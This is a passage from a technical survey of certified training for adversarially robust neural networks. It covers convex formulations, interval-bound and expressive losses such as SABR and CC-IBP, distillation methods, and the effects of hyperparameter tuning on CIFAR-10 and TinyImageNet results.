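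Their test of sampling doesn't settle the matter either. On 40 random points with two features, the training loss improved little beyond about 128 patterns. They compare this number with a theoretical limit of 11,239, which comes from the looser of the two formulas above. The binomial sum gives a limit of only 80 patterns for rank 2, or 1,562 if a constant feature raises the rank to 3, so 128 may not have been a small sample.

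### Experiments with the robust program

In the conference version of *Practical Convex Formulations of One-hidden-layer Neural Network Adversarial Training*, Bai, Gautam and colleagues compare the program with gradient training on two classes of CIFAR-10, using 600 images reduced to 147 features. They set ε = 10, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The 2021 version adds a test on the Mammographic Masses data, with 581 training examples, five standardised features and ε = 0.12. The convex methods sampled 36 patterns for the images and 120 for the medical data. The attack in the table is projected gradient descent, and the figures are averages over 7 runs for CIFAR-10 and 20 for the medical data.

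| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | Gradient, unaltered inputs | 79.6% | 45.6% | 0.315 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | Convex, unaltered inputs | 81.0% | 0.4% | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | Gradient, attacked inputs | 76.6% | 62.4% | 0.822 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | Convex, robust | 78.4% | 66.8% | 0.651 |
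| Mammographic Masses | Gradient, unaltered inputs | 81.1% | 52.8% | 0.414 |
| Mammographic Masses | Convex, unaltered inputs | 79.8% | 31.1% | 0.243 |
| Mammographic Masses | Gradient, attacked inputs | 81.4% | 74.0% | 0.696 |
| Mammographic Masses | Convex, robust | 80.0% | 75.7% | 0.966 |

On CIFAR-10, the robust program reached a lower objective than adversarial training, although it minimises only an upper bound. The gradient-trained network had 72 hidden units and the network from the convex program had at most 72, so a network of that size can reach an objective of 0.651. Adversarial training therefore left an optimisation gap of at least 0.17. Measurements of this gap are rare for neural networks, even small ones.

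The sampling guarantee does not account for the result, since it requires more patterns than examples for any choice of ψ and ξ. The learner used 36 patterns, while the number possible with 147 features could exceed $10^{143}$.

On the medical data, the robust program did much worse on the training objective. It reached 0.966, barely better than the 1 scored by a network that always outputs zero. But its accuracy under attack was slightly higher than that of adversarial training, and it took 38 seconds of computing time instead of 143. The objective is thus a poor guide to accuracy on new data here, and none of the theorems covers new data. Convex training on unaltered inputs showed a similar mismatch, fitting both training sets better than gradient training did but producing networks that were far easier to attack.

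### Starting from a trained network

Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) point out in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* that programs with sampled patterns can end up much worse than ordinary gradient training. Their method instead takes the patterns and the sizes of the output weights from an already trained network. That network satisfies the constraints of the new program, so the program's solution has an objective value at least as good as that network's.

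This does not work directly for the robust hinge program, because a trained network will often have units that switch inside some example's box. Yin and Lesage-Landry instead penalise an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of Euclidean distance the input moves. They get the bound from a semidefinite program with its own multipliers, and alternate between updating the multipliers with the weights fixed and updating the hidden weights with the multipliers fixed. Both steps are convex and neither can raise the objective, but the procedure is not guaranteed to find the best network overall.

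They tested networks with 100 hidden units on regression, where an attacker tries to increase the prediction error. On one data set, *machine*, their networks had the lowest median error across attack sizes of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 with all three starting methods. On others, including *solar*, *servo* and *wine*, this held for only some of them.

### Polynomial units

ReLU units are hard to handle under attack because a change to the input can switch them on or off. Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, replace them with units that output $0.09t^2+0.5t+0.47$ for a weighted sum $t$, a quadratic that approximates the ReLU. They fix the length of each weight vector $u_j$ at 1 and penalise the output weights $\alpha_j$ by $\beta\sum_j|\alpha_j|$.

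The score is then a quadratic function of the input, and the weights affect it only through two positive semidefinite matrices,

$$Z=\sum_{\alpha_j>0}\alpha_j\binom{u_j}{1}\binom{u_j}{1}^{\!\top},\qquad Z'=\sum_{\alpha_j<0}|\alpha_j|\binom{u_j}{1}\binom{u_j}{1}^{\!\top}.$$

Optimising over the matrices instead of the weights is a semidefinite program. Dropping the rank condition introduces no error here, because a matrix of higher rank corresponds to a network with more hidden units. With $d$ features, $2(d+1)$ units are always enough. When a semidefinite relaxation is used to bound an attack, however, dropping the rank condition can make the bound loose.

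The attacker in this program may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. The margin after a move δ has the form $\delta^\top Q\delta+g\cdot\delta+h$, where $Q$, $g$ and $h$ are linear in $Z$ and $Z'$. It is at least $t$ for every permitted move exactly when some $\lambda\ge0$ satisfies

$$\begin{pmatrix}\lambda I+Q & g/2\\ g^\top/2 & h-t-\lambda\varepsilon^2\end{pmatrix}\succeq0,$$

where $\succeq0$ means positive semidefinite. One direction is easy to check. Multiplying the matrix by $(\delta,1)$ on both sides shows that the margin minus $t$, plus $\lambda(\|\delta\|^2-\varepsilon^2)$, is never negative. Within the attacker's limit, the λ term is zero or less, so the margin must be at least $t$. The converse is a classical theorem about pairs of quadratic functions, the S-procedure. The convex program therefore has exactly the same optimum as robust training of a wide enough polynomial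 network, without the restriction that ReLU units need.

Kuelbs and colleagues solved the program for two small data sets, one medical and one radar, and tested the networks with a one-step gradient attack that changes each feature by a fixed amount. On the Wisconsin Breast Cancer data, with a training radius of 1.5, the robust and ordinary polynomial networks both had 99.3% clean accuracy. At an attack size of 0.9, accuracy was 76.4% for the robust network and 15.0% for the ordinary one. On the Ionosphere data, robust training lowered clean accuracy from 83.1% to 80.3% and raised accuracy at an attack size of 0.25 from 52.1% to 64.8%. Training limited the Euclidean size of the attack, while the tests limited the change to each feature separately, so the exact training guarantee doesn't apply to these tests. A one-step attack can also miss changes that would fool the network.

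### The last layers of a larger network

To handle larger images, Kuelbs and colleagues kept the earlier layers of a trained ResNet-18 fixed and used gradient methods to retrain only its last two layers on CIFAR-10. For ReLU units, they sampled 500 patterns and replaced the robust constraints with penalties. They reported that violations of the constraints stayed negligible.

| Last two layers | Training images used for them | Clean accuracy | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
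|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | all | 94.0% | 38.6% | 17.0% |
| Robust polynomial | 1% | 93.4% | 55.8% | 30.8% |
| Robust ReLU | 1% | 93.5% | 38.9% | 16.8% |
| Robust ReLU | all | 92.0% | 67.6% | 40.1% |

The polynomial layers did better with little data, which Kuelbs and colleagues attribute to their being less flexible and so less prone to overfitting. The main comparison was with a ResNet-18 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which reached 52.0% and 16.9% under the two attacks. That method looks for weights that can be changed slightly without raising the loss. It never trains on attacked images, so the comparison doesn't show that convex training beats adversarial training. The attack was probably also weak, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually keep almost no accuracy under strong attacks of 8/255.

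The program for the last layers also defends against changes to the features that the earlier layers produce. A tiny change to the pixels can move those features a long way, so robustness within a fixed distance in feature space does not certify robustness to changes in the image. A certificate for the image would also have to bound the attack's effect through the earlier layers. Bai and colleagues expect their robust analysis to extend to deeper networks that have convex reformulations, but Kuelbs and colleagues still list convex adversarial training for deeper networks as future work.

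## What is gained by training between an attack and a bound?

For deep networks, the learner still has to follow the gradient of some estimate of the robust loss. Training on attacks produces accurate networks that are hard to certify, while training on interval bounds makes them easy to certify but less accurate. Since about 2020, the most successful methods for ReLU networks have trained on an estimate between these two.

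A loss between an attack and a bound may be above or below the true robust loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. A branch-and-bound verifier has to check each input after training, which moves much of the computation from training to deployment. Two forward passes are often enough to certify a new input for an interval-trained network, whereas a network trained on an intermediate loss may need the full verifier for every input.

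### COLT: attacks inside the relaxation

Balunović and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, let the attacker search inside the verifier's convex relaxation for points where certification fails. Their method, convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT), begins with ordinary adversarial training. It then freezes the first layer, computes a relaxed set that contains everything this layer can output, and trains the remaining layers on attacks that search this set. Each later stage freezes one more layer and repeats the process. Each stage shifts gradually from the previous stage's loss to its own and adds a penalty on unstable units in the next layer.

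In the example network from the earlier sections, the true worst margin is 0.5 and the interval bound is −1.5. COLT's relaxation, DeepZ, lets the attacker reach a margin of −0.5 once the first layer is frozen. No real input produces that margin, but a verifier with the same relaxation would fail to certify the example. A perfect search of the relaxed set would give an upper bound on the robust loss. COLT searches with gradient steps, which can miss the worst point, so its loss is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

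COLT certified 60.5% of CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255, with a clean accuracy of 78.4%. However, it is awkward to use because every stage needs a separate radius and penalty weight.

### IBP-R: a penalty on the area of the relaxations

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, replaced the stages with a single objective. For an unstable unit with limits $l<0<u$, the triangle relaxation has area $-lu/2$, and this area is zero once the unit is stable. Their method, IBP-R, minimises

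$$\mathcal L\big(f(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),y\big)+\rho\sum_{\text{unstable}}\frac{-l\,u}{2}$$

plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. IBP supplies the limits. The attack searches a region at least 1.6 times as wide as the one the verifier will check, so that the network ends up with some margin to spare. If the attack succeeds on an example, the learner leaves out the area term for it, because a tighter relaxation can't help to prove something false.

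The area is only a rough substitute for the bound gap. In the example network, both units have limits of ±2, so the total area is 4. Halving the weights into these units and doubling the weights out of them changes neither the margin nor any relaxed bound, but it cuts the total area to 1. The weight penalty doesn't prevent this, since the absolute weights add up to 6 before and after.

IBP-R worked about as well as COLT. At ε = 2/255, it certified 62.0% of CIFAR-10 images with 78.2% clean accuracy, and it trained in less than a third of COLT's time. Both methods did poorly at ε = 8/255, where they certified about 28% of images while interval training certified 35%.

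### SABR: intervals around an attack

*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) presents SABR, a method that runs interval propagation on only a small part of the perturbation set. SABR first attacks the example with projected gradient descent. It then places a box of radius $\tau\varepsilon$, with τ between 0 and 1, around the input the attack found, and shifts the box inwards if it extends outside the perturbation set. Finally, it propagates intervals from this box and trains on the resulting margins. Setting τ = 0 gives adversarial training, and setting τ = 1 gives interval training.

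In the example network, suppose the attack finds $(1,0)$. The centre of the small box moves to $(1-\tau,0)$, so the weighted sum at each hidden unit has centre $1-\tau$ and radius $2\tau$. Each unit then outputs at most $1+\tau$, and the margin is at least

$$2.5-2(1+\tau)=0.5-2\tau.$$

This bound holds inside the small box, but the learner has no guarantee for the rest of the perturbation set.

Shrinking the box can narrow the intervals more than proportionally. If a ReLU's input interval has centre −1 and radius 2, its output lies between 0 and 1. If the radius is cut to 0.5, the input is always negative and the output is always 0. Müller and colleagues prove that the average width after a ReLU grows faster than linearly with the width before it, provided that negative centres are more common than positive ones, as they found in trained networks.

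In three CIFAR-10 networks compared at ε = 2/255, interval bounds over the full perturbation set left 1.2% of units unstable after interval training, 3.7% after SABR and 65.5% after adversarial training. This helps explain why branch and bound can finish on the SABR network, since a verifier needs to split only unstable units. The SABR network also kept more of its units active than the interval-trained one.

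### TAPS: an attack that starts from intervals

TAPS, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, divides the network instead of the perturbation set. It propagates intervals through the early layers to get a box of possible activations. A gradient attack on the later layers then searches this box for the activations that give the highest loss. The intervals tend to overestimate the worst-case loss and the attack tends to underestimate it, so the two errors partly cancel.

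Suppose an activation $a$ can range from 0.5 to 1.5, but interval bounds allow 0 to 2, and the later layers compute the margin $1.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a)$. The true worst margin is 1. Using intervals through the whole network gives −0.5, while an attack on the later layers finds 0.5 at $a=0$ or $a=2$. If the attack stops early at $a=1.3$, it gives 1.2, which is higher than the true worst margin.

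A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box instead of the full perturbation set. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) lists about 39 hours of training for STAPS on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, compared with about 5 hours for the simpler methods it proposes, though on different hardware.

### Expressive losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues suspected that these methods owed their success less to their particular designs than to a property that simpler losses could share. Let $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ be the loss at the input an attack found and $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$ the loss computed from interval bounds. They call a family of losses $\mathcal L_\alpha$, with α between 0 and 1, expressive if

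$$\mathcal L_0=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}},\qquad \mathcal L_1=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IBP}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}\le\mathcal L_\alpha\le\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IBP}},$$

and $\mathcal L_\alpha$ increases continuously with α.

The true robust loss lies in the same range, so some α gives it exactly for any one example and network. But that α differs between examples and changes as the weights change, while the learner uses one fixed value throughout.

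The simplest expressive losses are weighted averages. Let $z_{\mathrm{adv}}$ be the vector of margins at the attacked input and $\underline z$ the vector of interval bounds. CC-IBP averages the margins and then computes the loss, while MTL-IBP averages the two losses:

$$\mathcal L_\alpha^{\mathrm{CC}}=\mathcal L\big(-[(1-\alpha)z_{\mathrm{adv}}+\alpha\underline z],\,y\big),\qquad \mathcal L_\alpha^{\mathrm{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IBP}}.$$

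Cross-entropy is convex in the margins, so the loss at an average of margins is at most the average of the losses at those margins. MTL-IBP's loss is therefore at least as large as CC-IBP's for the same α.

In the example network, with an attack that finds the true worst margin, CC-IBP trains on a margin of

$$(1-\alpha)\times0.5+\alpha\times(-1.5)=0.5-2\alpha.$$

At α = 0.25 this margin is 0, so the logistic loss is 0.69. MTL-IBP gives a loss of $0.75\times0.47+0.25\times1.70=0.78$. Both are higher than the true robust loss of 0.47.

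The two losses also weight the interval bound differently in the gradient. Suppose the network improves until the attacked margin is 5 while the interval bound stays at −1.5. At α = 0.25, CC-IBP's averaged margin is then about 3.4, so its loss is nearly zero and training does little to tighten the intervals. MTL-IBP keeps the interval loss as a separate term, so its gradient with respect to the interval bound is about 25 times as large. This fits the values De Palma and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, which were α = 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.004 for MTL-IBP.

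A third version, Exp-IBP, averages the logarithms of the losses. Its loss is also never larger than MTL-IBP's, and is 0.65 in the example. De Palma and colleagues found Exp-IBP much more sensitive to α on some data sets.

SABR is also expressive, with τ playing the role of α. In the example network its margin is $0.5-2\tau$, which equals CC-IBP's when α = τ. The two differ when the attack is weak. Suppose the attack stops at $(0.6,0)$, where the margin is 1.3. At α = τ = 0.25, CC-IBP then trains on a margin of 0.6 and SABR on 0.3. The true worst margin, 0.5, lies between them.

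### What happens as α changes

Müller and colleagues trained networks with τ between 0.0125 and 1 and certified each on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with three verifiers (intervals, DeepPoly, and branch and bound). At τ = 1, the choice of verifier made little difference. As τ fell, clean accuracy rose, but the share of images certified with intervals dropped quickly, even though the networks had been trained with intervals. The share certified with DeepPoly dropped more slowly. With branch and bound, certified accuracy first rose, because the networks were more accurate and the verifier could still prove them robust, then fell once τ was too small.

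De Palma and colleagues found much the same when they varied α. Clean accuracy fell steadily as α grew, while certified accuracy under branch and bound could rise and then fall. The best compromise at ε = 8/255 was near α = 0.5 for all three of their losses. At ε = 2/255 it was near 0.01 for CC-IBP and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP. Larger perturbations give branch and bound more work than it can finish, so training has to make the network easier to verify.

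The table shows the percentage of images that each verifier certified for networks trained with CC-IBP. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. The branch-and-bound verifier had up to 30 minutes per image.

| Data set and ε | α | IBP | Better of CROWN and IBP | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.00% | 52.37% | 63.78% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.05% | 23.58% | 26.39% |
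| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 34.02% | 34.02% | 35.27% |

At ε = 2/255, interval bounds certify none of the images, but a 1% share of the interval bound in training was enough for branch and bound to certify almost two thirds of them. At 8/255, the network is still close to an interval-trained one, and the extra computation of branch and bound adds little.

The gain over pure interval training is also larger at 2/255 than at 8/255. At 2/255, CC-IBP reached 80.1% clean accuracy and 63.8% certified accuracy, compared with 68.1% and 56.2% for the best interval-trained network that De Palma and colleagues cite. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 48.9% to 53.7%, but certified accuracy rose only from 35.0% to 35.3%, which is about one standard deviation across repeated runs (0.29 points). De Palma and colleagues tuned on the test images, as was common in this field, so the figures are probably slightly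 optimistic.

The attack matters most when ε is small. De Palma and colleagues also trained CC-IBP with the unaltered input in place of the attacked one, and raised α to compensate. This is close to the mixture that Gowal and colleagues had used. At 2/255, the change lowered certified accuracy from 63.8% to 38.8%. At 8/255, certified accuracy fell only from 35.3% to 33.2%, while clean accuracy rose from 53.7% to 58.0%. A one-step attack was nearly as good as an eight-step one at 2/255 and slightly better at 8/255, so the attack can take little computation.

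### Is it better to be close to the robust loss?

Müller and colleagues attribute SABR's success to its accurate estimate of the robust loss. De Palma and colleagues doubted this and tested it on CIFAR-10. They held out a fifth of the training images, trained networks with five values of α for each loss, and estimated the robust loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per margin on 100 held-out images. They then chose α once to minimise the sum of the clean loss and the estimated robust loss, and once to bring the training loss as close as possible to the estimated robust loss. The table gives clean and certified accuracy on the test set after retraining on all the training images.

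| ε | Loss | Lowest combined loss: α | Clean / certified | Closest to robust loss: α | Clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01 | 79.95% / 63.70% | 0.003 | 81.93% / 61.12% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.007 | 79.26% / 63.33% | 0.003 | 79.86% / 62.43% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.01 | 79.69% / 63.33% | 0.003 | 81.48% / 60.01% |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.5 | 53.62% / 35.11% | 0.7 | 51.45% / 35.29% |
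| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.3 | 57.15% / 33.84% | 0.3 | 57.15% / 33.84% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.4 | 57.23% / 33.47% | 0.7 | 51.95% / 35.01% |

At 2/255, the loss closest to the robust loss gave lower certified accuracy in all three cases, and the better networks came from losses that overstated the robust loss. Closeness therefore doesn't explain why these methods work at small radii. At 8/255, the closest loss gave slightly higher certified accuracy for CC-IBP and 1.5 points higher for SABR, but lower clean accuracy. De Palma and colleagues judge the results by the sum of clean and certified accuracy, which favours choosing α by the sum of the two losses.

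Another of their results is harder to reconcile with Müller and colleagues' explanation. For the tests at 2/255, SABR used a radius of 4.2/255 for its attack and small box, so the box could lie well outside the perturbation set that the verifier checks. A box outside that set can't succeed by containing the worst permitted input. The larger radius also weakens the argument from expressivity, because CC-IBP and MTL-IBP used the same enlarged attack but computed their intervals for 2/255. An attack beyond the permitted set can have a higher loss than the interval bound, and the training loss then lacks the ordering that the definition requires.

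On TinyImageNet, the choice among CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR mattered much less than their settings. De Palma and colleagues retuned SABR by lowering τ from 0.4 to 0.01 and making the weight penalty 50 times stronger, which raised certified accuracy from 20.5% to 25.9% and clean accuracy from 28.9% to 38.7%. With SABR retuned, the three losses differed by only about half a point in certified accuracy.

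These settings include more than α. In 2021, Fan and Li trained with MTL-IBP's formula at α = 0.5, using a stage-by-stage procedure like COLT's, and interval bounds certified 26.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues reached 34.6% with the same formula and α. They attribute the difference to dropping the stages and to using Shi and colleagues' starting weights and regulariser.

The experiments also don't show that a loss has to be expressive. No setting turns COLT or IBP-R into interval training, which may explain why they fall behind at 8/255, but they also differ from the expressive losses in other ways. In 2026, De Palma still describes expressivity as crucial, based on the 2023 experiments. Kaulen and colleagues searched over many settings at once and found that the form of the loss makes some difference. SABR generally did better where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP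 gave stronger certified accuracy.

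## How close do trained classifiers come to their bounds?

For most trained networks, the true robust accuracy takes too much computation to find, but it lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. The gap between the two consists of correctly classified images that the attack failed to change and the verifier failed to certify. For each of these images, either a stronger attack would find a perturbation that changes the prediction, or a verifier with more time would prove that none exists.

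De Palma measured both scores for networks trained with CC-Dist, which adds guidance from an adversarially trained network to the CC-IBP loss. The attack was AutoAttack, and a branch-and-bound verifier ran for up to 600 seconds per image. The scores are averages over six training runs. ImageNet64 is the set of downscaled ImageNet photographs on which Gowal and colleagues had tried IBP.

| Data set and ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
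|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.19 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.35 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% | 4.69 points |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% | 4.23 points |

Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 620 are undecided at ε = 2/255 and 135 at 8/255. A perfect verifier could therefore raise certified accuracy at 8/255 by at most 1.35 points.

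A poor classifier can still have a small undecided share. One that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label scores 10% on all three measures, with nothing undecided. Certified networks mainly lose clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network that guided CC-Dist had the same architecture and classified 88.23% of unaltered images correctly at 2/255 and 78.16% at 8/255, about 7 and 23 points more than the networks it guided.

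The two measurements only loosely bound the adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy. At 2/255 it kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified only 6 of the 500 images it tried (1.2%). At 8/255 it kept 41.62% under attack, and the verifier certified none. The true robust accuracy may well be close to the AutoAttack figures, since AutoAttack is a strong attack, but nobody has proved this.

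De Palma ran these certifications on the first 500 test images because certifying adversarially trained networks takes so long. On some data sets those images are unrepresentative. The CC-Dist network for TinyImageNet had a certified accuracy of 32.6% on the first 500 images but 27.88% on the whole test set, and the one for ImageNet64 had 5.6% on the first 500 and 13.96% on the whole set. The adversarially trained TinyImageNet network had 17.4% on the first 500, which is comparable with the 32.6% but not with the scores in the table.

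### Learning from a network that is hard to certify

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In CC-Dist the student imitates the teacher's features, which are the outputs of the last hidden layer. Let $t_i$ be the teacher's value for feature $i$ on the unaltered image, $h_i$ the student's value on the attacked image, and $\underline h_i$ and $\overline h_i$ the student's interval bounds over the perturbation set. The method moves $h_i$ part of the way towards each bound,

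$$a_i=(1-\alpha)h_i+\alpha\underline h_i,\qquad b_i=(1-\alpha)h_i+\alpha\overline h_i,$$

and adds the penalty

$$\frac5w\sum_i\max\big((a_i-t_i)^2,\ (b_i-t_i)^2\big)$$

to the CC-IBP loss, where $w$ is the number of features.

Suppose the teacher's value is 1, the student's value under attack is 0.8, and the interval bounds are 0 and 2. Before the factor $5/w$ is applied, the penalty is 0.04 for α = 0, which ignores the bounds, and 1 for α = 1, which uses only the bounds. For α = 0.5, the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.4 and the penalty is 0.36. De Palma uses the same α here as in the CC-IBP loss, so the margin that CC-IBP trains on is exactly the lowest one the last layer can produce from features between $a_i$ and $b_i$.

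De Palma also trained networks with the same code but no teacher, to isolate the teacher's effect. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by one percentage point, and the change in certified accuracy was within the noise. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points and certified accuracy by 1.2. The networks trained with the teacher also took longer to verify. The estimated time for the whole CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 rose from about 20 hours to about 30.

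The teacher has to be robust, since teachers trained only on unaltered images gave worse results. But a stronger teacher did not always produce a stronger student. On TinyImageNet, De Palma tried an 18-layer residual network that was more accurate than the usual seven-layer teacher (50.9% against 47.2%), but its student was about a point worse on both clean and certified accuracy. The 18-layer teacher had trained for 30 epochs instead of 100, so the test doesn't rule out larger teachers.

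Melis and colleagues published a simpler version, AD-CERT, in June 2026. The student imitates the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features, and the interval bounds stay out of the imitation. With $p_t$ and $p_s$ for the probabilities of teacher and student, the loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t(x)\,\|\,p_s(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IBP}},$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term amounts to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, so it always rewards a larger one. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target instead. If the teacher gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1, the student's best margin is ln 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the objective smoother. The first term is not a lower bound on the robust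 loss, so AD-CERT is not an expressive loss in the strict sense, but it certified slightly more images than every earlier ReLU network in their comparison.

On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.08% at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, with clean accuracies of 79.21% and 53.69%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 68.39% and 36.69%, so about 3.3% and 0.9% of images were neither certified nor successfully attacked. AD-CERT has slightly higher certified accuracy than CC-Dist but somewhat lower clean accuracy.

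Melis and colleagues also retrained CC-Dist in their own code, with the same teacher as AD-CERT. The retrained network's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, compared with the 64.60% De Palma had reported for one of the original networks. Its clean accuracy and accuracy under attack were within a point of the original, so it was mainly harder to verify, with about 10 points undecided. They used AD-CERT's settings, which favours AD-CERT, but the most important ones matched the original. Melis and colleagues therefore name the teacher as the main remaining difference. They saw a similar trend with other teachers and concede that more tuning could narrow the gap. The two versions of CC-Dist differ by about five points, while AD-CERT beats the published CC-Dist score by only half a point, so the ranking of the two methods is not secure.

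In another experiment, they removed the interval term and trained students at 2/255 on the teacher's probabilities alone. A student trained only on unaltered images had 30.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one trained on attacked images had 73.62%, slightly more than its teacher. De Palma found that CC-Dist works about equally well when the student's features come from the unaltered image. The two findings are compatible because the CC-IBP part of the CC-Dist loss still uses attacked images.

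### What retuning the older methods does

Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one network per method is a poor way to rank them. *CTBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, put the main methods into common code and tuned each by grid search, with up to 250 trials. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it showed that careful tuning raises certified accuracy, but its gains often came with lower clean accuracy.

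Kaulen and colleagues instead search for a trade-off curve, or Pareto front, made up of the networks that no other network beats on one measure while at least matching on the other. Their search fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and picks the next settings by how much they are likely to extend the curve. It varies the learning rate, the schedule, the training radius, the attack and the loss weights together. Each method got three runs of 100 trials per benchmark. To save time, they certify networks during the search with only IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, then use branch and bound to check a selection of the best networks for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

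The table gives clean and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues picked each retuned network from their curve for comparison with the *CTBench* result above it. The last two rows are the published distillation results, each from a single network.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, *CTBench* | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
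| IBP, retuned | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP, *CTBench* | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR, *CTBench* | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15% / 64.44% | 56.06% / 34.26% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| MTL-IBP, *CTBench* | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
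| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

CROWN-IBP, a method from 2019, gained almost nine points of clean accuracy and nearly four of certified accuracy at 2/255. The certified gain may be larger, since De Palma lists 53.97% for what appears to be the same *CTBench* network. CROWN-IBP now trails MTL-IBP by 3.6 points of certified accuracy instead of 7.3. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in IBP and CROWN-IBP to gradually lowering κ, the weight on the clean loss, a step that later work had dropped as unnecessary.

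Retuning also achieves much of what distillation does. Another retuned SABR network reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy at 2/255, close to CC-Dist, without a teacher. On TinyImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP certified 2.5 points more than AD-CERT at nearly the same clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues did not include the distillation methods in their search, so it is unclear how much a teacher would add to a well-tuned method. The fairest evidence that a teacher helps is still De Palma's comparison of training with and without one.

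At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely improved since 2021. AD-CERT's 35.84% is less than a point above what plain interval training reached that year. Clean accuracy has improved more, by five to seven points. In the search at this radius, all four methods contributed networks to the combined trade-off curve, and IBP and CROWN-IBP did best where clean accuracy was high. Kaulen and colleagues count only differences above half a point as significant, because scores varied by up to that much when they retrained with other random seeds.

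The results on MNIST at ε = 0.3 look similar. Retuned interval training certified 94.00% of the test images with 98.52% clean accuracy, and AD-CERT certified 93.98% with 98.85% clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues think interval-based methods have probably reached their limit on this benchmark.

Their curves may still miss good networks at small radii, where branch and bound improves most on faster verifiers. For MTL-IBP, the rank correlation between the faster verifiers' results and the final branch-and-bound results was only 0.33 at 2/255, compared with 0.98 at 8/255. Each correlation comes from about a dozen networks that had already reached the curve, so neither is precise. Still, the search could have discarded a network that branch and bound would have ranked first.

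### Tuning on the test images

The De Palma and Kaulen teams both tuned their settings on the test images, as is common in the field. Among hundreds of trials, some settings will do well on those images by luck. The certificates are still valid, because a proof for an image doesn't depend on how the network was chosen, but the share of images certified is likely to be lower on new images.

Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. On the test images, the resulting curves were worse everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that published results substantially overstate performance on new data. Some of the drop could instead come from having fewer images to train on, unless the networks were retrained on all of them after tuning. Even so, many reported improvements are about a point or less, and an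 error of that size in the scores would be enough to hide them.

Longer time limits for verification made little difference to these comparisons. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 curves unchanged and reduced the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours. Kaulen and colleagues therefore want the field to aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than raise time limits to certify a few more images.

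### Networks with a built-in limit

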